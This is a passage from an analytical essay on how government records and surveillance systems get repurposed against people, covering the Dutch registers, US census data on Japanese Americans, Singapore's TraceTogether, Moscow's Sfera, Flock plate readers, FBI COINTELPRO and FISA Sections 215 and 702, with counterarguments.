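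In Lithuania and Ukraine, however, the killers often shot people close to where they lived, after herding them into ghettos or with the help of local collaborators. Killers did not need a register when neighbours would point people out. Finding Jews across a Dutch city and putting them on trains was a different task. Tammes accepts that addresses proved fatal in Amsterdam, where police under a collaborating chief used them to collect thousands of people from their homes in the evenings. Tammes also writes that the high Dutch death rate seems partly due to registration, which is hard to reconcile with the article's conclusion that the comparisons offer no evidence that registration even helped the killers. Denmark does not settle the matter either, because although the occupiers there had no list, Danish Jews also had a leaked warning and could escape by boat to Sweden.

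The register's separate effect on the death rate is therefore unknown. A cautious citizen in 1938 could have pointed out that it covered everyone, included religion and was always up to date, but could not have pointed to any abuse of it.

### The US census and Japanese Americans

The United States had no change of regime, and its law protected the people in the records. The 1929 census act limited answers to statistical use, allowed only sworn census employees to see individual forms, and barred any use that would harm the person concerned. Anderson and Seltzer trace in *Discussion* how the government removed this protection.

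In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence agencies proposed opening individual census records to investigators. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover said the Census Bureau had repeatedly refused to give information about people under investigation, including one Japanese American. The Census Bureau's director, William Lane Austin, opposed the proposal. Its sponsors dropped it in early 1940 because it might discourage people from answering that year's census and would be unwise before an election.

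Austin had to retire in early 1941. Within days of succeeding him, J. C. Capt was working on a bill to open the records. It passed the Senate but stalled in the House of Representatives. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, Capt asked for an executive order instead, but did not get one. The budget director then refused to include the change in the administration's draft of a war powers bill. Capt arranged for a House committee to receive it as an amendment in February 1942, and it became law in late March. By then the pressure to lift confidentiality had lasted more than two years, and the head of the agency that had promised confidentiality led the final effort.

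Some of the harm required no change in the law. The 1929 act protected names, but the bureau could publish tables showing how many people of Japanese descent lived in a small area. It gave the military such tables, some for single city blocks, and the army used them when it forced Japanese Americans from their West Coast homes. Anderson and Seltzer call these figures "meso data", totals for areas small enough that officials can use the numbers to find a vulnerable group. Confidentiality rules that protect only individual forms don't prevent this use. In the early 2000s the bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security neighbourhood figures on Arab Americans, and a bureau official later pointed out that the figures were already public.

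For decades the bureau denied that it had also handed over names. In 2007 Anderson and Seltzer reported finding memos in Commerce Department files that proved it had, as Scientific American's *Confirmed* describes. On 4 August 1943 the Treasury secretary, whose department included the Secret Service, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau supplied them within seven days. The official reason was a threat against the president, allegedly made 17 months earlier, but the man accused of making it had since been in hospital with schizophrenia.

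Seltzer infers from the speed of the reply that such disclosures were already routine. That is plausible, but the files contain no similar request about Japanese Americans elsewhere, and in 2007 it was still unclear whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the list. The evidence is much stronger for the block tables than for any wide use of names. The bureau's help did not cause the removals, which a government commission later blamed on race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. Hoover, who had wanted the records, thought nobody had made the security case for mass evacuation.

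The 1942 provision expired in 1947, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007), and census confidentiality returned. This is an exception to the ratchet, but the government had already used the data against the people in it.

### A health promise in Singapore

Singapore's TraceTogether, an app and a small token, recorded which users had been near one another so that health officials could trace COVID-19 infections. It did not track location, and it deleted the encrypted records on each device after 25 days. Many people were wary at first. Take-up reached almost 80 per cent of residents after officials gave assurances about privacy and decided to require TraceTogether in some public places, according to Manila Bulletin's *Singapore admits police can access contact tracing data*.

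On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether police could use data from TraceTogether, Singapore's contact-tracing programme. Desmond Tan, a minister of state, said they could because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation (Tan's *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used* (2021)). This contradicted earlier official statements (CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*). The police's power also covered data from the country's check-in system and from a tracing device for migrant workers.

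The next day Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, explained the contradiction: "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC" (Balakrishnan's *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021)). If so, nobody had expanded the permitted uses of the data. The police power under the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) was older than the app, and the promise to use the data only for health purposes had never had legal force. A lawyer could have spotted this on launch day by asking which general search powers applied to the new records.

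Within days, the government admitted its mistake in a statement on the digital ministry's website, MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). In February parliament passed a law that limited police use to seven categories of serious offence. Dewey Sim reported in the South China Morning Post that the government would have to return to parliament to add any more. The law confirmed police access and set the first firm limit on it. According to Smart Nation's *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, the law did not apply to anonymised and aggregated data, so it would not have covered the kind of figures that exposed Japanese Americans.

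The authorities later shut the system down and deleted the personal data, apart from data kept for one criminal matter. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Infectious Diseases (Amendment) Bill passed in Parliament* reports that parliament then voted to repeal the 2021 provisions because they no longer had anything to govern. Balakrishnan knew of only one occasion when police had used the data by January 2021. The broken promise may have damaged trust, but nothing suggests that the police used TraceTogether against lawful opposition. If broken promises are counted as an early indicator, this one belongs among the cases that ended without such abuse.

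### Metro gates and number plates

Sfera, the facial recognition system in Moscow's metro, was officially meant to modernise the metro and speed up payment, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a comparison by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez. By 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many previous protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of large public holidays, before any planned demonstration.

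The system drew on passport and public service databases, so a person's passport photograph could help police find them at a ticket gate. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement and intelligence agencies from its limits on handling, keeping and transferring data. But given the 2017 decree on metro cameras, payment may have been only the most attractive of several intended uses.

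Flock Safety, an American company, supplies cameras that read the licence plates of passing cars. Its network covers more than 6,000 cities. Each police force, business or homeowners' association owns the data from its own cameras, and many share it, so a search can reach far beyond the town whose council approved the cameras. Informal sharing also gives federal agencies a way around state limits on plate data.

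Police have to log a reason for each search, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* cites investigations that found many reasons too vague to audit, which makes the log a symbolic safeguard. An auditor who reads "investigation" cannot tell whether the officer was looking for a stolen car or monitoring a political rally. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported more than 4,000 searches by state and local police that were for federal agencies or had a possible immigration focus. In November the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported on more than 12 million logged searches and found that over 50 agencies had run hundreds of them in connection with protests. Some of those searches may have concerned real crimes at the protests, but nobody can tell from the log when the officer typed only "protest".

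Some states and cities have tried to limit the sharing of plate data. Illinois forbids its use for immigration enforcement, and in August 2025 its secretary of state said an audit had found that Flock let the federal border agency see Illinois data. Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies. Evanston, a city near Chicago, moved to end its contract, and Austin in Texas had already let its own programme lapse. But each decision covers only one place, and others continue to share data. In some states, Flock has also begun to block searches that give a forbidden reason, but an officer can avoid the block by giving a vague one.

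### Linking federal records in the United States

Federal agencies hold much fuller records about Americans than any camera network does. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records, saying this would help stop waste, fraud and abuse. In April the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement the addresses of people under criminal investigation. The Department of Homeland Security also linked Social Security records to its system for checking immigration status, which states can use to check the citizenship of registered voters.

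Court rulings up to the start of 2026 went both ways. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, to see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. Two judges in Washington reached different results on tax data because one examined the agreement to share it and the other examined how the IRS had carried it out. In May 2025 Dabney Friedrich declined to block the agreement, since tax law lets the IRS disclose addresses for some criminal investigations. By November, when Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled, ICE had asked about some 1.28 million people and received addresses for about 47,000. She found that the disclosures had probably broken the law, partly because ICE's requests lacked the addresses that the statute requires, and suspended the policy.

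Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In August 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, barred the US health department from giving immigration officials Medicaid data from the 20 states that had sued. In December he ruled that, from January 2026, the department could share basic details such as addresses, but not medical records.

Most of these were early rulings in continuing cases. They depend largely on what the statutes permit and on whether agencies explained their change of policy, so Congress could remove any protections they gave by amending the law, as it did for the census in 1942. The main targets so far are immigrants whom the government wants to deport. This repurposes records on a very large scale, but it differs from using them to punish political opponents.

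### Six systems in six countries

Sania, Ziosi and Barez asked whether the features that help AI systems serve authoritarian ends differ between kinds of government, and they expected large differences. They followed six systems through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, links to other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. They then looked for features that made coercion easier or weakened accountability.

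| System | Stated purpose | Some of the features they identified |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, United States | Solving crime | Vague search logs, private owners under weak oversight |
| Facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Wide police discretion, no specific regulation |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | More wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants |
| Lavender, Gaza | Identifying militants | Human checks that reportedly took 20 seconds |
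| Policing platform, Xinjiang | Security | Merged personal data, explicit targeting of Uyghurs |
| Sfera, Moscow | Metro payment | Use of civil databases, legal exemption for police |

Different types of government shared some of these features. Both the United States and China had broad data links, and both the American and the Israeli systems had checks that users could ignore. Centralised systems such as Sfera faced few outside checks because the executive controlled them. Fragmented systems such as Flock were hard to regulate because the company, the police and the camera owners could each regard misuse as somebody else's responsibility.

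This is useful as a list of things to inspect, but it is weak evidence about what leads to abuse. The researchers included only systems in one of three classes (surveillance, predictive policing or information control) from an earlier framework of AI-enabled authoritarianism co-written by Barez. They did not look for the same features in a sample of ordinary, harmless databases, where broad data links may be just as common. They relied on public sources, mostly in a one-month search in 2025, and found less about oversight and safeguards in the Chinese, Russian and Israeli systems. They left the study of features that might prevent authoritarian outcomes to future work.

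That last omission matters most for democracies. Amsterdam abandoned its fraud model after bias audits, while Moscow's police used Sfera to arrest protesters, though both systems had features on the list. Courts, elections and auditors probably explain much of the difference, but the comparison was not designed to measure their effect. *From Democracies to Autocracies* gives good evidence that democracies can build systems with dangerous features, but does not show that those features are equally dangerous everywhere.

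### The case for linking records

Defenders of linked records reply that keeping databases separate also protects cheats and criminals. In the Singapore debate, members of parliament who backed the bill said it was wrong to deny police another tool for solving serious crimes, as BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. Balakrishnan took responsibility for the false assurance but still thought it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021). The argument has force, because a murder victim's family would find it hard to accept that the police may not look at a record that could identify the killer.

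The best evidence for reusing records concerns fraud. Congress gave the US Treasury temporary access to the full Social Security list of deaths to stop payments to dead people. In January 2025 the Treasury said that five months of using the list had prevented or recovered $31 million in payments, and it expected a net benefit of more than $215 million over three years. Officials can compare payments with a list of deaths without knowing where anybody worships or which protests they attend.

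The evidence on crime is less clear. Flock has said that police use its technology to solve about 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States, but that is the company's estimate of its own product. Even a correct figure would not show how many of those cases police would have solved by other means, or whether they needed a nationwide search to solve them. A detective looking for a stolen car may well need plate records from the next county. That is a good reason both to have a shared system and to make officers record a case number.

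Repurposing records can also make the original data less reliable. Anderson warned in 2007 that a company whose census answers ended up with antitrust investigators would not answer honestly the next time. Any benefit to one investigation has to be weighed against poorer data for other uses, such as planning hospitals and tracing infections. The size of that loss depends on whether people can choose to take part, and Singapore's residents had little choice once shopping malls required the contact-tracing app.

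Old records can also help victims. Seltzer and Anderson point out that population data have provided important evidence for prosecuting human rights abuses. In April 1946 the Dutch authorities told municipalities to send in their cards marked with a J so that they could be destroyed. But many municipalities had kept copies of the lists they had made for the German police, and Croes and Tammes later used them to work out how many of the people listed in each town had survived.

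## Political spying under a vague mandate: the FBI from 1936 to 1976

The FBI's monitoring grew for decades, as Sweden's did, but the Bureau also used it against lawful opposition, in a country with free elections and independent courts. The details are unusually well known because a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church obtained the Bureau's internal memos in 1975 and questioned senior officials. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes programmes that began with limited aims, such as identifying foreign spies, and expanded until they covered people who had broken no law.

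### From crimes to opinions

Federal agents had investigated Americans for their opinions during and after the First World War, and in the raids of 1920 they seized thousands of foreign radicals for deportation. Harlan Fiske Stone, who became attorney general in 1924, tried to end this by limiting agents to investigating conduct that federal law forbade and leaving "political or other opinions" alone. An agent could tell whether a case met this test, because the law defined crimes and a court would eventually examine the evidence. But Stone's limit was an executive instruction that Congress never made law, so a later president could drop it on his own authority.

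In August 1936 Franklin Roosevelt, worried about Communist and fascist movements with foreign ties, asked the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, for a broad picture of their activities. The Bureau was now to keep the president informed about whole movements, whether or not anyone had committed a crime. For legal cover Hoover relied on an appropriations law that let the Bureau investigate matters for the State Department, and the secretary of state made a request. Few others knew, and in 1938 Hoover advised against seeking new legislation because it would draw attention to the expansion.

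The usual word for the new targets was "subversive", which nobody had defined. Robert Jackson, attorney general in 1940, said publicly that the law had no definite standard for subversion, as it had for murder or larceny. He added that people in office tend to see subversion in anyone who wants to replace them. On 21 May that year, Roosevelt's press secretary wrote to Hoover about citizens who had sent telegrams opposing the president's defence policy, and the White House asked the FBI to file their names.

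On the same day, Roosevelt authorised wiretaps on people suspected of subversive activities, although a 1934 law appeared to forbid wiretapping. The attorney general was to approve each one. The FBI began opening mail in 1940, and the Church Committee counted twelve illegal mail-opening programmes that the FBI and the CIA ran between then and 1973. The Bureau also kept a list of people to detain in a national emergency. Attorney General Francis Biddle ordered Hoover to abolish the list in 1943, but Hoover renamed it and kept it going without telling him. At one point it held at least 26,000 people.

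### Why the files stayed open

Two working rules expanded the FBI's vague mandate almost automatically. The first was that a lack of evidence did not end a case. In 1964 the New York field office concluded that an adviser to Martin Luther King Jr. was not a Communist sympathiser. Headquarters told it to keep investigating because there was also no substantial evidence that he was anti-Communist. The Bureau investigated the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organisation, for Communist connections for over twenty-five years, although a report in the first year had found that it tended to avoid them.

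The second rule was that the Bureau could investigate any group that a "subversive" group might be trying to influence, so each target led to others. In the 1960s headquarters told every field office to look into every "free university" because some had come under subversive influence. Informants joined the women's liberation movement, and one reported that each woman at a meeting had said she felt oppressed. The files accumulated because these investigations, unlike criminal ones, did not have to end in a charge or a decision that there was no case.

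Other agencies were also collecting information, often from the same material. At a Church Committee hearing in 1975, senators heard that FBI reports had supplied much of the raw information for the domestic files of the Army and the CIA. The committee's main counts were as follows.

| Agency | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Total by 1975 | Over 500,000 domestic intelligence files at headquarters |
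| FBI | 1940–1966 | At least 130,000 letters opened in eight cities |
| CIA | 1953–1973 | Nearly 250,000 letters opened, about 1.5 million names indexed |
| CIA, Operation CHAOS | 1967–1973 | Some 300,000 people indexed, files on about 7,200 Americans |
| National Security Agency | 1947–1975 | Millions of private telegrams obtained from three companies |
| Army | Mid-1960s–1971 | Files on an estimated 100,000 Americans |
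| Internal Revenue Service | 1969–1973 | Files on more than 11,000 people and groups |

These figures overlap, so adding them up would count some people several times, but one FBI file usually covered more than one person or group. The FBI relied more on informants than on wiretaps. In a random sample of domestic intelligence cases, 83 per cent involved informants and 5 per cent electronic surveillance. The FBI and CIA also broke into homes and offices without warrants hundreds of times in the 1960s alone, sometimes to steal membership lists.

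### From watching to disrupting

The Bureau's purpose changed again in 1956, when its leaders, frustrated by Supreme Court rulings that made it harder to prosecute Communists, started COINTELPRO, a secret programme to damage the party by other means. Until then the main danger to targets had been how someone might use their files, but now the Bureau itself set out to "disrupt" groups and "neutralize" individuals. A history summarised by the Office of Justice Programs (1992) covers five such operations, against the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalists and the New Left (the student and anti-war movement of the 1960s).

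Agents wrote anonymous letters to get people sacked or to break up their marriages. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as informants, which exposed them to attack. Before one demonstration they filled in forms offering housing that did not exist, so protesters would waste hours looking for it. In 1969 headquarters approved a letter warning the leader of a Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping he would retaliate. A Justice Department review in 1974 counted 3,247 proposed actions, of which the Bureau had carried out 2,370.

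Field offices needed approval from headquarters for such actions, so COINTELPRO had a control. But the reviewers worried mainly about whether an action would embarrass the Bureau, and no judge saw the proposals. Hoover told Eisenhower's cabinet and some attorneys general a little about the work against Communists and the Klan, but much less about the later operations.

The campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. shows how far the FBI's targets had moved from spies. In August 1963 the Bureau's own intelligence division reported that Communist attempts to influence the civil rights movement had obviously failed. Hoover rejected this, and within days of King's speech at the March on Washington the same division was calling him the country's most dangerous black leader. Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved a wiretap that autumn. Agents later hid microphones in King's hotel rooms, and the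 Bureau mailed him a recording with a note that he and his advisers read as suggesting that he kill himself. In 1968 King still advocated non-violence, but headquarters feared that he might abandon it and become a "messiah" for black nationalists.

Many outsiders saw part of this campaign. The Bureau tried to discredit King with members of Congress, ambassadors, churches, universities and the press, and it gave material on his Poor People's Campaign to friendly reporters who agreed to hide its source. Most recipients would not have known about the recording. But some knew the Bureau was spreading damaging material about a private citizen, and for years none of them stopped it.

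### What people could have noticed

Some warning signs were public from early on. Anyone could learn from Jackson's 1940 speech that the target category had no definition. A lawyer could also have found that no statute set out the FBI's power to investigate subversion, and that no judge had to approve a wiretap or hidden microphone placed for intelligence purposes. Congress funded the work each year and seldom asked what the money was for. These signs were present about sixteen years before COINTELPRO began, including when the Bureau was chasing actual Soviet spies, so they could show that nothing would prevent abuse but not whether it was happening.

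Other signs would have been far more telling, but only insiders could see them at the time. The Bureau gave presidents political gossip about their rivals and critics. Truman received reports on labour unions' negotiating plans, Eisenhower on Eleanor Roosevelt's social contacts, and Johnson on events at his own party's 1964 convention. The Bureau also kept some of its methods out of its official records. Officials acknowledged in a 1966 memo that break-ins were clearly illegal, and they filed the paperwork under a "Do Not File" procedure so that they could destroy it later. The detention list that survived Biddle's order was another sign hidden from outsiders.

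Rumours did circulate, and Senator Philip Hart told the committee that members of his family had insisted for years that the FBI was doing such things, and that he had assured them they were wrong. His reaction was reasonable given what he knew, because people often make such accusations without grounds and the evidence that would have settled the matter was in the Bureau's files.

### How it came out

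On 8 March 1971 a group calling itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into the Bureau's office in Media, Pennsylvania, and stole its files. The burglars posted copies to newspapers and members of Congress. One document urged agents to interview more New Left activists to increase their paranoia and convince them there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Another mentioned COINTELPRO without explaining it. Hoover closed COINTELPRO in April. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued for documents about the programme and received the first in December 1973. A year later Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home, and in January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up the Church Committee.

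The monitoring continued after the FBI closed COINTELPRO. The FBI opened 65,000 domestic intelligence files in 1972, the year after the burglary. When the committee reported in 1976, informants were still noting what members of the Socialist Workers Party thought about food prices, although the FBI had by then conceded that the party had committed no crimes.

It took a burglary to expose the spying because the internal controls depended on people who wanted the work to continue or preferred not to know about it. Attorneys general were supposed to approve wiretaps in writing beforehand, but this safeguard was often symbolic because they sometimes gave approval only afterwards. In 1954, weeks after the Supreme Court had denounced the use of a microphone in a suspect's bedroom, Attorney General Herbert Brownell told Hoover that the ruling did not apply to national security and left the Bureau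 to its own "intelligent restraint". William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years, testified that he had never heard anyone ask whether a course of action was lawful. Officials did discuss "flap potential", the risk of a scandal.

Even a presidential decision could fail to reach the people carrying out the surveillance. In 1970 the heads of the FBI and CIA signed a document for Richard Nixon that proposed resuming mail opening. In it they correctly described the practice as illegal but falsely said it had stopped. Nixon approved the plan and withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA kept opening letters throughout.

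According to a footnote in the Church Committee report, the FBI had such a good record of advising suspects of their rights in ordinary criminal cases that the Supreme Court held it up as a model for local police in 1966. The same organisation, under the same director, was running COINTELPRO at the time. But in criminal cases, agents expected a defence lawyer to challenge their methods before a judge. The two kinds of work differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that outside scrutiny mattered more than the character of the staff.

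### The case for the Bureau

The FBI faced real threats. The number of Soviet officials in the United States rose from 333 in 1961 to 1,079 by early 1975, and the committee examined cases in which the FBI had uncovered foreign agents. The Bureau attributed 89 bombings in 1975 alone to terrorists. Its informants had revealed a plan to ambush police officers and another to dynamite two city blocks. A routine check of its files for the names of people seeking press passes for a foreign leader's visit led to the discovery of weapons and an assassination plot. That last case complicates the argument against large files, because the check would have found nothing if the Bureau had not already recorded the person's links to violent groups.

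Some people who would condemn COINTELPRO's tactics against student protesters may object less to their use against the Klan. Klan members murdered civil rights workers, and many southern police forces and juries let them escape punishment. An FBI informant in the Klan helped to convict the killers in one such case, but he had also beaten people severely while on the Bureau's payroll. An agent explained that nobody could be both an angel and a good informant in the Klan. But once the FBI had permission to act secretly against the Klan, it chose its next targets by the same secret process.

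Defenders can also say that the Bureau was doing what elected leaders wanted. Every administration from Roosevelt's to Nixon's, Democratic and Republican, permitted or encouraged political intelligence. The presidents therefore share the blame, but the danger looks greater, because voters could not stop the practice by changing the party in the White House. Each new president inherited a service that he found useful.

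The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, studied some 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974. It estimated that 1.3 per cent led to a conviction, or roughly 230 cases, and that about 2 per cent gave the FBI advance knowledge of any activity, legal or not. The FBI objected that the study focused on individuals and neglected groups. The auditors replied that they had sampled enough files on organisations to know that such files rarely gave warning of violence either.

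Another of the committee's statistics is weaker than it looks. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI conducted more than 500,000 investigations of "subversive" people and groups, yet nobody had been prosecuted since 1957 under the laws against planning or advocating the overthrow of the government. The total counts leads followed by different field offices as separate items, and the Supreme Court had narrowed one of those laws in 1957, which partly explains the lack of prosecutions. The auditors' figures are better evidence that most of the monitoring was useless for preventing violence. The committee still wanted the FBI to investigate spies and terrorists, but under a legal standard close to Stone's.

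### The guidelines of 1976 and their loosening

Attorney General Edward Levi issued new guidelines for domestic security investigations in the spring of 1976. Agents could open a full investigation only if specific facts gave reason to believe that a person or group was, or might be, engaged in activity that involved force or violence and violated federal law. The Justice Department reviewed these cases every year. Preliminary inquiries had a time limit, and agents could not recruit new informants for them. The number of domestic security investigations fell from more than 20,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by late 1976. Much of the fall came before the guidelines took effect, so public exposure probably caused a good part of it. The cutback was far deeper than one would expect from a strict reading of the ratchet.

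The committee had warned that exposure alone would not prevent a recurrence and asked Congress for clear legal standards. Congress put foreign intelligence wiretaps under a special court in 1978, but a bill to give the FBI a legal charter failed. Levi's rules therefore had the same weakness as Stone's, since any later attorney general could rewrite them.

Attorney General William French Smith rewrote Levi's guidelines in 1983. Under his version, a "reasonable indication" of a criminal enterprise was enough to open an investigation, and advocating a crime could justify one unless there was plainly no prospect of harm. The FBI was already investigating CISPES, a group opposed to American policy in El Salvador. The investigation eventually involved more than fifty field offices and led to no charges. Levi's limits had not covered the case because the Bureau treated it as foreign intelligence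 and international terrorism, which had separate, partly secret guidelines.

After the September 2001 attacks, John Ashcroft let agents attend public events to look for terrorism without any prior lead. In 2008 Michael Mukasey created a category called the assessment, for which agents need an authorised purpose but no factual basis for suspecting anyone. During an assessment they may use informants and follow people in public. The rules forbid investigating people solely for their lawful speech, but this gives little protection because an agent can usually name a second purpose. This is a safeguard rollback, since the stated aim of preventing violence has hardly changed since 1976.

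Known abuses since then have been much milder than COINTELPRO. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI investigations of several advocacy groups and found no general policy of targeting them for their views, though some cases had a weak factual basis. In one, a supervisor sent an agent to an anti-war leafleting event in Pittsburgh in 2002, largely to give him something to do on a slow day, and the agent photographed the people there.

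## Safeguards that weaken while the power stays: US surveillance law after 2001

An attorney general could loosen the FBI's guidelines by signing new ones. The limits on wiretapping for foreign intelligence looked harder to loosen, because Congress wrote them into the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) and set up a court to apply them. Under the act's original rules, which still apply to individual wiretaps, the government must show a judge probable cause to believe that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The chief justice picks the court's eleven federal judges, who sit in secret and usually hear only the government's side.

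The court sometimes refuses. In January 2025 it rejected an FBI request to use a classified technique because the Bureau had not shown that foreign agents were using each of the places or accounts involved, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The court's orders for individual targets are also fairly rare, with an estimated 606 targets in 2025, 49 of them American. After 2001, however, the government built much larger programmes that did not need an order for each person.

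### Telephone records and Section 215

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The programme first rested on the president's authority alone. In 2006 the government secretly moved it onto Section 215 of the Patriot Act, as Schneier and Cohn recount in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (2026). Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation, and until then the government had used it only for targeted requests. The government now argued, and the secret court accepted, that practically every phone record in the country was relevant because investigators might need to search any of them later.

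This was a safeguard rollback. The aim was still to find terrorists and the word "relevant" was still in the statute, but the relevance test had become a symbolic safeguard because every record passed it. In Sweden, anyone could read the lower thresholds in the published law, whereas an American who read Section 215 in 2007 could not have learned how the government was using it.

The court did impose one meaningful limit, which was that analysts could search the records only for numbers they had reason to link to terrorism. In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had for years been checking new records against a list of numbers, most of which did not meet that standard. The judges had been relying on the agency's inaccurate descriptions of what it did.

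Journalists and campaigners tried from late 2005 to make the government disclose the programme, but it confirmed the programme only in 2013, after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the next month. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them with a specific search term. Schneier and Cohn point out that the government could still collect a great many records this way.

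By then, good evidence showed that the bulk phone records programme had achieved little. In 2013 officials had credited surveillance with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist events. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified files, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme was illegal.

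Defenders can compare the records to insurance, which is not a waste of money just because the house hasn't burned down. This is fair for rare disasters, and seven years is a short test. But the same argument would justify keeping any record about anyone, so a government can't use it to decide which records are worth keeping.

### How Section 702 works

Under Section 702 of FISA, which Congress passed in 2008, the NSA needs no individual court order to target a foreigner abroad, such as a chemicals trader in Istanbul who often writes to a cousin in Ohio. It relies instead on a certification in which the attorney general and the director of national intelligence tell the FISA court what kinds of foreign intelligence they want. By 2025 the court had approved certifications on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and drugs. The court also reviews the agencies' rules for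 choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the collected messages. If satisfied, it approves the certification and rules for up to a year.

An analyst then records why the trader is likely to have information of an approved kind, and the government orders the email company to hand over the trader's messages. Those messages include the cousin's side of the correspondence. Officials call this incidental collection because the cousin is not the target, but it happens whenever a target corresponds with an American.

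The FBI receives a target's messages only if the target is relevant to one of its own full national security investigations. According to ODNI, about 3 per cent of targets, or roughly 10,600, met that test in 2025. An FBI agent can search those messages for the cousin's name or email address without a judge's approval, as long as the search is reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence. To intercept the cousin's email directly, the Bureau would need a court order based on probable cause, and the long dispute over Section 702 is mostly about this difference.

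### Misuse and the limits that followed

Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff ran more than 278,000 searches that did not meet the legal standard, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They looked up Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, donors to a congressional campaign, journalists, members of Congress and crime victims. The court described the violations as "persistent and widespread".

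Some of these people were the kind the FBI kept files on in the 1960s. But the searches covered people on both sides of politics, which suggests carelessness more than a campaign, and no public evidence shows that the Bureau harassed them as it had harassed COINTELPRO's targets. The searches do show that an agent could look up a protester in an intelligence database without adequate reason, and that agents could run thousands of such searches before anyone stopped them.

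The numbers then fell sharply. In these ODNI figures, "Americans" includes permanent residents and many American companies and associations, and the FBI's years run from December to November.

| Year | Foreign targets (estimated) | FBI search terms for Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 |

*Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, gives the FBI's figure for 2022 as 119,383. Searches had therefore halved before Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act in April 2024. In one earlier change, the FBI altered its systems so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 messages in a search, instead of having them included by default.

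The 2024 act wrote that setting into law. It also requires agents to give a written reason and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching for an American. With narrow exceptions, they may no longer search solely to find evidence of a crime. The Justice Department must audit every search within 180 days, so an auditor should at least be able to object to an entry as vague as those in the licence plate logs. The fact sheet reports a compliance rate of 98.9 per cent. If that holds for all of the 2025 searches, about 80 broke the rules, a tiny fraction of the violations between 2020 and early 2022.

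Those figures come from the agencies. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, objected that the FBI has failed to track all its searches and that the true number may be much higher. ODNI calls the latest rise in searches slight, although it was 34 per cent. Some of its counting rules, however, inflate the total. One person may account for ten search terms, and if a batch of fifty terms includes a single American, the FBI counts all fifty.

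The same act also widened the power by extending the duty to help with surveillance to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Goitein calls the companies and organisations now covered a "dizzying range". Congress also added the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence. On Naarttijärvi's three axes, Section 702 became wider while the safeguards on FBI searches became stronger, so it is hard to call the act either a rollback or a reform.

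The court had some effect here too. In February 2025 it refused to approve the new certification covering drugs because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter test the law sets for information about Americans. The agencies rewrote the rules, and the court approved the certification seven weeks later.

### The case for Section 702

The intelligence agencies argue that the court could not hear a separate application for every Section 702 target. There were almost 350,000 targets in 2025, nearly 600 times as many as the court's individual orders covered. Many applications would also fail, since a foreign official's assistant, for example, may know a great deal without being an agent of a foreign power. Foreigners abroad have no clear claim to the protection of the US Constitution, and American companies carry much of their correspondence. If the government ignored this source,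 it would have to justify that choice after an attack.

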